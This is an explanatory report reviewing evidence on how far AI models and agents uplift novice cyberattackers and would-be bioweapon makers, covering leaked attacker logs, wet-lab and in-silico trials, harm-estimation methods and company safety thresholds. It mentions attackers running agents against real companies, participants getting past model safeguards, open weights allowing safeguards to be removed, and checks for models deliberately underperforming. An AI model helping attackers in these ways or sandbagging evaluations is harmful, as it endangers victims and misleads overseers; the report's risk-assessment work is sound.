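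The affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, were in a much better position because they already had channels for selling data and a name that victims had reason to fear. One affiliate ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map showing where the cardholders lived. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies that he was also extorting. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work in one theft, which gave the attackers login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Faster break-ins give these people more to sell through a business they already have, while a beginner would first have to build one.

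Payment cards are among the easier kinds of stolen data to sell. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes another exposed server, from which an attacker had used two AI agents to steal 737,793 cards from three payment processors. We can't tell from the size of the theft whether the attacker was a novice, or whether anyone managed to use the cards before the banks cancelled them.

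Smart contract thieves don't need to find a buyer for stolen data, but it is harder to tell whether they used AI. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has counted $36.7 million stolen from contracts whose developers hadn't published the source code. AI agents can plausibly help with such thefts, since compiled code is slow for a person to read. But skilled people were reading compiled code long before language models existed, and a blockchain doesn't record which tools a thief used to plan the transactions. Without a thief's logs or a confession, the evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial, so the dollar total can't be used to measure uplift.

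### Who ends up in the records

Most of the detailed cases are public because the attackers made mistakes. The man in the OALABS logs kept his agents on a stolen server, and its owner noticed. BabidiGhost and the lone operator Trend Micro described both left their files exposed. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, built a collection from logs that attackers' AI tools had left behind. These attackers had all levels of skill, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), but all of them had failed to protect their logs.

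Careless attackers are probably less skilled on average, so leaked logs will tend to exaggerate the part that novices play. Suppose 1,000 novices and 100 experts use agents to attack companies, and 5% of the novices and half of the experts succeed. Each group then has 50 successful attackers. If researchers recover logs from one in five of the successful novices but only one in fifty of the successful experts, they will publish ten cases about novices and one about an expert. Readers could easily conclude that novices now dominate this kind of crime. They also wouldn't learn that 95% of the novices failed, because nobody would write about the failed attacks.

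In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, the threat analyst BushidoToken (2026) observed that smaller and newer ransomware groups were experimenting with attack agents, while partners of the leading operations were "conspicuously absent". He attributes this to the practical and economic realities of ransomware, which would fit the economic explanation for why AI-enabled crime seemed scarce in 2025. But the leading groups may just be better at hiding what they use; one of the small groups that researchers caught was running its agent from the same server as its public website.

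Anthropic's data have different gaps. The company can see only what people do with Claude, so someone like BabidiGhost, whose agent ran on a model from DeepSeek, would not appear in them. Attackers who disguise their work well enough never get banned. If more attackers switch to open-weight models, a fall in bans could mean that they had left Claude rather than stopped attempting attacks.

All of these organisations also have a commercial interest in the cases they report. SOCRadar, Trend Micro and Cisco sell security products, and alarming cases bring in customers. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed, because crimes committed with Claude are embarrassing, but publishing them lets the company show that it catches people and supports its argument for restricting its strongest models. These interests probably affect the choice of cases and the headlines more than the basic facts. Inventing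 1,000 sessions of logs would be hard, and SOCRadar discounted results that the agent had made up.

By contrast, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) examined underground markets and found that criminals were mostly using AI to speed up routine tasks and, contrary to expectations, had not embraced autonomous hacking systems. These findings date from June, before the SOCRadar cases. Both accounts can be accurate, because a few people running agents can cause many break-ins while most criminals use AI to write messages.

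The OALABS logs are a biased sample, but they are good evidence that at least one person with little apparent skill used public agents to break into real companies. They can't show how many others tried, or how far this person would have got with only the free attack tools that already existed.

### Aggregate figures

Figures for the whole internet avoid the bias towards careless attackers. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 1.4% of the software flaws recorded in 2026, much the same share as before (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). But the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November. A constant 1.4% share would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

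So exploitation grew at about the same rate as discovery. VulnCheck credits AI for most of the extra discoveries, but experts, novices or both could have carried out the extra exploitation. Exploitation may also rise further, since attackers sometimes take months to start using a flaw.

VulnCheck's percentage is also a poor way to detect whether AI is helping novices, because it is based on the number of flaws exploited rather than the number of victims. BabidiGhost's 1,093 takeovers relied on two flaws, according to his own files. The US government had added one of them to its list of exploited flaws in August, two months before his campaign began. An agent could help thousands of beginners attack neglected systems through flaws like these without changing the percentage.

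## When the last step is physical: studies in biology

The attacks described so far happen mostly on computers, where an AI agent can do much of the work. To make a biological weapon, somebody also has to do laboratory work by hand. Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much AI models help novices with biology, one with problems on a computer and the other in a laboratory. AI helped a lot with the computer problems, but there was no significant gain on the laboratory trial's main outcome.

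### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, according to *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* in Issues in Science and Technology. A baker can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it feels elastic, but has to handle dough to learn what that feels like. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes laboratory skill as muscle memory and sense memory that people pick up from hands-on mentors.

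Language models learn mostly from what people have written down, so they may lack this kind of knowledge. Even a model that had it would need information about what was happening at the bench, and a novice may not notice the detail that matters or know how to describe it. If so, a model could help someone plan an experiment that they still couldn't carry out.

Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge offers. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. They work for SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. Their argument is about how much tacit knowledge an attacker needs and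 whether a novice could acquire it in the time available, not whether such knowledge exists.

### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight biology tests. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use leading models from mid-2025.

The study had two groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and did longer coding tasks. They usually did one task each, either with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

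AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The gain is large, although the results on written questions come from only ten people, and some participants already had experience in evaluating or prompting models.

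Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, so these scores don't show that the novices were as capable as experts.

On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than novices using AI. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. People who deferred more to the model tended to do better, so probably many of the others were overruling correct answers.

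The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model is especially useful on such questions. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore come from access to those questions.

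AI didn't help on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the paper the task was based on. They suspect this removed the need to search for information, which is where AI would otherwise have helped. If they are right, a novice who had already found the right paper would gain much less from a model. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

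The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure is worrying, but some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices at Active Site, a research nonprofit. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet, including videos, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so refusals probably mattered less than in RAND's trial of cyberattacks.

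Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks, with unlimited attempts but no technical guidance from staff. Three "core" tasks used low-risk materials to represent the main stages of building a virus. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

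The task figures below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
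| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all the core tasks, five of the 76 without AI and four of the 77 with it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as this one had.

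The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main outcome would have been, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished and because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

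The evidence that AI helped with intermediate steps is somewhat stronger. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, though these results aren't independent, because anyone who reached a late step had usually completed the earlier ones. For each of four tasks, the researchers estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. As in RAND's trial, AI seems to have helped novices get started and keep going more than it helped them finish.

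The table also shows how multiplying success rates can mislead. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the 12% of the group without AI who produced it had completed two of the three core tasks. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at those two, about 2% of the group (0.18 × 0.12) would have completed all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, presumably because people who could produce the virus were also more likely to succeed at assembling DNA.

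Most experts had expected AI to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work every day have forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

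### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Results on the individual tasks suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain why novices struggled in the laboratory. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. AI's largest apparent benefit was also on this task. AI seemed to make no difference to how well novices assembled DNA, even though part of that task was pure computation.

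In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at the DNA task. Before the hands-on work, participants had to make choices that they could have worked out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

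The participants' notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones, or had chosen an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a workable plan on their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, about double the 21% that the original count implied. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

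Hands-on skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so correct advice might not have raised the others to the same 41% success rate. The counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people without AI planned any better.

If we generously assume that correct advice would have given all 60 people who started the task a 41% chance of finishing it, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished instead of 12. That would double the success rate on one task, but a person who completed it could still fail at the others.

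### How both results can be true

The two studies used similar models but gave people very different tasks. In a test question, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right technical terms. In a laboratory, the novice has to realise that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are much better at this, which would explain why a model that scores well on experts' questions may still be of limited use to a novice.

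Mistakes can also do more damage in a laboratory procedure than on a test, because one early error can waste all the work that follows. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when AI-assisted novices said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Someone that overconfident could follow a bad plan in a laboratory for days.

Some information is also easier to show than to write. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident that it was useful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, but this is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

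Part of the contrast comes from how the studies report their results. Going from 5% to 17% on the computer problems is a gain of 12 percentage points. AI's apparent gain at growing cells was 14 points, but because 55% of people succeeded without AI, the success rate was only 1.25 times higher with it. In odds, the measure Zhang and colleagues use, that gain was about 1.8-fold. This is still well below their 4.16, but the difference is smaller than comparing 4.16 with 1.25 suggests.

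The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit, though it is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks.

### Small samples, helpful observers and unusual volunteers

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how hard such studies are to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "real uplift" for an increase in what people can physically do, as opposed to what they know. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

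On the first attempt, one person without AI and three people with it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A final laboratory test confirmed the product for two people without AI and three with it. With groups this small, one person can change the result by 20 percentage points. The apparent size of the effect also depends on which outcome a reader picks.

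The observers also affected the results. They had to be there for safety, but they offered expert help to volunteers who got stuck, including help with writing prompts. A novice working alone would not have had this help. It may also have hidden some of AI's benefit, because volunteers without AI could ask an expert instead. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that most of the group without AI could complete the procedure with some help, which left little room for AI to improve the result.

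Employees of a national laboratory aren't typical novices, and are even less like typical attackers. Participants in the larger trial were also unrepresentative. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, although none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do each task separately, so even the nine who finished had not shown that they could set up and complete a whole project alone. On the other hand, a determined attacker could spend far longer than eight weeks.

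Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed descriptions of how people use AI rather than statistical significance. Their own observations partly support this. When they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that didn't exist on the equipment, which a table of successes and failures wouldn't have shown. But a government that wants to know how many more people could complete the work with AI also needs a comparison between large groups.

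Studies on paper are cheaper, but they leave out the physical step. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold method that scores written plans. The AI developer Reflection also used written plans to compare its Beam model with the open-weight Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total score. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the comparison can't establish that because it was small and had no group working without AI.

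### What newer models might change

AI companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, according to an account by one of its co-authors (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The newer models also give much better answers to badly written questions, which should particularly help novices. A repeat of the trial would therefore likely show a larger benefit, though good advice was only part of what participants needed.

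Their method resembles an idea in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). Researchers would record where people in a trial go wrong and turn those failures into test questions for later models. They could then put the questions to each new model and run a full trial only when the answers change. The questions would still test only the models' advice, so they could miss a change in how well people follow it.

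Other tests give mixed evidence of models' progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks thought to matter most for real-world risk. But when *LABBench2* (2026) reworked an older set of research tasks to be closer to real work, the models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%.

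Choosing what to do next is still difficult for the strongest models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the grading criteria. These criteria came from the laboratories' actual decisions, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it. An expert might be able to supply such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, so these models may still help experts more than novices.

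Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only slow change. After learning the trial's results, they gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They hadn't seen the later reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a faster rise.

### Why software is easier for an agent

Cyberattacks differ from laboratory work in ways that make it much easier for an AI agent to complete the last mile.

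| | Attacking software | Laboratory work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | Often within seconds, sometimes with an error message | Often hours or days later, sometimes with no clear cause |
| Trying again | Usually cheap, and an agent can run many attempts at once | Uses up materials and days of work |
| Who carries out the step | The agent | A person, or a robot that people set up and maintain |

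The difference in retries can be large. Suppose each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success. An agent that makes one attempt an hour has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 48 hours. A person whose attempts take three days each could make 13, one after another, in the trial's 39 sessions, which gives a 49% chance. If the approach was wrong, the agent would usually find out sooner.

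Biology and cybersecurity looked more alike when people were using chatbots. RAND's cyber trial also found mostly insignificant gains, but within months an agent could solve all of the trial's challenges by running the commands itself. In biology, even with a better model, the novice still has to do the bench work unless a machine can do it.

Machines can already do some of the laboratory work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and laboratory instruments, while researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that automated laboratories can design, run and analyse experiments within limited set-ups, but are not general scientists that can work unattended. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that people still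 have to step in when the machines go wrong.

Training robots in simulation doesn't remove the problem. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that can carry out several fixed procedures on a simulated bench, but its developers say there is still a substantial gap between that and a system anyone would trust with a real experiment. Equipment drifts, materials vary and things fail in ways the simulation didn't include, while a copied blockchain behaves much like the real one. A novice who wanted a robot to do the laboratory work would also need access to one, but an agent attacking a network needs only a computer and an internet connection.

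## Estimating how much harm AI adds

A trial can show that AI helps more people complete an attack, but governments also need to know how much extra damage will follow. That depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and how much each success harms the victims.

### The basic sum

Expected harm is the average damage to expect over a period, usually a year. The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

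Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The harm AI adds is the harm done with AI minus the harm that would have been done without it. For example, suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt, and every success costs the victim $10,000.

| Invented figures | Attackers | Chance of success | Successes | Expected harm | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
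| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $100,000 | – |
| AI raises the success rate | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| AI also doubles the number of attackers | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

A large enough trial could detect the rise in the success rate from 1% to 5%, but not the doubling in the number of attackers, because the researchers decide how many people take part and ask all of them to attack. Combining the trial's result with the old number of attackers would put the added harm at $400,000, less than half the true figure.

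Trials do provide some evidence about the number of attempts. If AI made novices 2.2 times faster, as RAND's trial tentatively suggested, they could make 2.2 times as many attempts in the same number of hours.

The last row of the table assumes the newcomers are as capable as the existing attackers, but people who attack only because AI made it easier are probably less skilled. If the newcomers succeeded 2% of the time, the total would be $700,000. The damage per success can also change, for example if AI lets people attack richer targets. This calculation can overstate harm when attackers compete for the same money. Once a thief has emptied a smart contract, the next thief gets nothing, so doubling the number of thieves may not double the amount stolen.

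Anterola and colleagues apply this method to cybercrime, with a separate calculation for each kind of attack. They start from a 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 1% increase would therefore add about $5 billion of harm. If they had started from the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, the same 1% would be only $166 million. The $500 billion estimate includes what organisations spend on defence as well as the damage from attacks.

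Anterola and colleagues also multiply AI's contribution by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's service, lower for one that only approved users can get, and possibly above 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. They chose these factors, the success rates and the numbers of attacks themselves, and present them as illustrations.

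### Where AI could make attacks cheaper

One way to predict whether AI will lead more people to attack is to estimate how much it cuts their costs. Suppose an attack brings in $7,000 but costs $10,000: $500 for planning, $8,000 for building an exploit and $1,500 for cashing out. Nobody motivated by money would attempt it. Halving the cost of planning saves only $250 and leaves the attack unprofitable, but halving the cost of the exploit lowers the total to $6,000 and makes it profitable.

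*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, uses similar reasoning. It argues that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it could sharply reduce the time, labour and expertise needed for phases of an attack that used to be demanding or beyond less skilled attackers, and make attacks much easier to repeat on many targets.

The researchers started with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had collected, and records of other incidents. From these they chose seven representative types of attack. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type, the phases that slow human attackers down and give defenders the best chance to stop them. They wrote 50 challenges to test whether a model could do the work in different phases.

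The researchers propose tracking the cost of a basket of attacks as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of their 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest, but that model is long out of date. Their criticism of other tests has held up better. They found that evaluators concentrated on exploiting flaws and paid too little attention to how AI could help attackers avoid detection and keep their access.

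Recorded attempts show where attackers wanted AI's help, which may not be where they were stuck. To judge which attacks were likely, the researchers relied partly on the activity of known, organised hacking groups, whose bottlenecks may differ from a novice's. A challenge score can show that a model is able to do a phase of an attack, but not how many hours an attacker would save or how many more people would then attack.

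### From test scores to estimated harm

Murray and colleagues tried to fill that gap in December 2025 by converting models' test scores into estimates of annual damage. They built nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, in six steps:

1. Choose a set of attacks that represents the wider threat.
2. Divide each attack into steps and set up a sum with the four factors above.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
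4. Choose tests whose scores indicate how much a model could help. They used Cybench and a second test, BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

For one of the nine, the ransomware model, they ran a Delphi study with human experts, who made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They also had language models play the part of experts and produce estimates for all nine, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

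The last step uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how the experts' uncertainty about each factor affects the total. Each expert gives a range for every factor. A computer draws a value at random from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely different totals are.

For example, suppose each of the four factors has a 90% range from half to double its central estimate. If all four were at the top of their ranges, the total would be 16 times the central estimate, but four such errors in the same direction are unlikely. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is about a quarter to four times the central estimate. For a central estimate of $500,000, that is $125,000 to $2 million. The range would be wider if an expert who overestimated one factor tended to overestimate the others. Murray and colleagues run the simulation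 for each expert separately and then pool the results, so disagreements between experts also widen the final range.

In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones. So an estimate based only on success rates would have missed much of the effect in these models too. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

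The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest AI systems. The simulated experts generally predicted less uplift than the humans and gave narrower ranges. The published uncertainty ranges are therefore probably too narrow for the eight models without a human Delphi study.

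### How well scores predict real attacks

The weakest part of this method is the link between a test score and what happens in a real attack. Murray and colleagues' experts estimated that link using their own judgement, not data from attacks where researchers knew both the model's score and the outcome.

Other results in this field show how wrong such a link could be. Park and Gleason's agent scored 50% when it could look up the original thefts, but 10% once they prevented this. Using the first score as a thief's chance of success would have made the estimate of harm five times too high. Tests also usually use targets that researchers know are vulnerable, whereas BabidiGhost's agent took over only about 5.5% of the servers it targeted.

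Scores are also a poor guide to whether criminals will use a capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that adoption depends on whether AI makes attacks cheaper, easier to repeat, simpler to carry out or harder to detect. They warn that researchers have overestimated a threat this way before. Since 2013, computer scientists have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an AI system misreads them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical techniques from this research to cause harm in a working system.

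Their warning was reasonable in early 2025, but criminals have adopted AI agents much faster than they adopted adversarial examples. Agents can do work that criminals already wanted done. Adversarial examples are often unnecessary because a simpler method works, such as wearing a mask to fool a camera.

### Rare successes

A successful attack with a biological or chemical weapon could do so much damage that a few extra successes would matter more than a general improvement in attackers' performance, and an average can hide those few successes.

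Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of successfully carrying out an attack, and AI raises ten people's chances to 91% but doesn't change the others'. The average chance rises only from 1% to 1.9%, but the expected number of successful attacks nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. A trial with 45 people using AI would probably miss the effect completely, because there is a more than 60% chance that its sample would include none of those ten.

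In a July 2026 study of a pre-release Amazon model, Gupta and colleagues set several criteria in advance instead of relying on one average effect. They had 527 participants with limited technical training each plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some wrote a plan with AI, some without it, and some wrote one without AI and then revised it with AI the next day. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

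Uplift counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for people writing new plans and for people revising old ones. This criterion still compares averages. The 0.9-percentage-point increase in the example above would fall far short of the required 10.

A separate criterion, reliability, is whether AI-assisted plans seem likely enough to succeed. Gupta and colleagues took the threshold for each area from records of past plots or thefts. Each rating below is the lower of two averages, one from a group of technical experts and one from a group of experts in how attackers operate.

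| Area | Delivery: threshold | Delivery: AI-assisted plans | Mass casualties: threshold | Mass casualties: AI-assisted plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 17% | 8% | – | – |

In the nuclear area, "delivery" means stealing and smuggling material. Only the radiological area met both the material-uplift and reliability criteria. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

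The reliability criterion accounts for rare successes, because its thresholds for mass casualties are only a few per cent. But it too relies on average ratings, so it would miss the ten dangerous people in the example, whose group averages 1.9%. It also has no comparison group. Plans written without AI might have passed the radiological threshold too, so passing it doesn't by itself show uplift.

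The thresholds are also unreliable. Only 3 of the 42 recorded radiological plots ended with someone using a weapon, which makes that threshold easy to exceed. No recorded biological plot caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues based the 4% on attacks with at least ten casualties. The experts may also have rated the plans too highly. They gave chemical plans an 11% chance of releasing the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, although fewer than one in ten past releases caused 100 or more casualties.

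A better test for rare successes would report both the average score and how many people produced a plan above a high standard, with and without AI. It would still need a much larger sample to detect successes as rare as one person in a hundred.

### What would trigger the companies' thresholds

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The main thresholds for how much a model helps non-expert attackers are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

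| | Whom the biological and chemical threshold covers | Compared with | Cyberattack threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not specified for known weapons | None |
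| Google | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The wording of Google's cyberattack threshold comes from the September 2025 version, which Anterola and colleagues quote.

None of these thresholds covers people with no training. The English and philosophy graduates in Zhang and colleagues' biology study would probably not count as novices under OpenAI's definition. Gupta and colleagues defend excluding such people by arguing that they couldn't act on a model's advice. That argument is plausible for laboratory work but weak for cyberattacks, where an AI agent can carry out the attack itself.

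OpenAI's cyberattack threshold covers a model that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It doesn't mention novices. The matching tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with AI laws, refers to substantial uplift for "small organizations". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google's depends on the harm that would follow.

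Estimates of added harm also depend on the baseline. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 doesn't measure marginal uplift, because it leaves out the other models that attackers can use today. OpenAI accounts for those models separately, with a rule that it may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do this only if it says so publicly, remains more protective than the other company and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

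No company's decision depends on a trial with novices. OpenAI first runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance. It can then order deeper studies, including laboratory trials with people, before an internal advisory group weighs all the evidence. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong case that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy as current in December.

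Google assesses models against "critical capability levels", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. In April 2026 the company also introduced lower "tracked" levels in some areas, according to an update to an announcement by Google DeepMind (2025). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both kinds of level, along with testing by outsiders and checks for whether the model deliberately underperformed.

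OpenAI based its "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra on the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, shortly before the decision on Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

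All of these thresholds are for severe harm, so they poorly fit what novices seem most likely to do. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If AI enabled 50,000 extra thefts of $20,000 each, victims would lose $1 billion in total, but no single theft would come close to the threshold.

### Mandatory reporting

RAND recommends that governments require AI developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. It also wants researchers to agree on standard tests of uplift and to make studies of people working with AI a normal part of cybersecurity assessments.

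The two proposals depend on each other. A legal duty to report would produce figures that nobody could compare if each company could choose its own novices, baseline and time limit. A company that wanted a low figure could recruit complete beginners and give them one afternoon. Anterola and colleagues also complain that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

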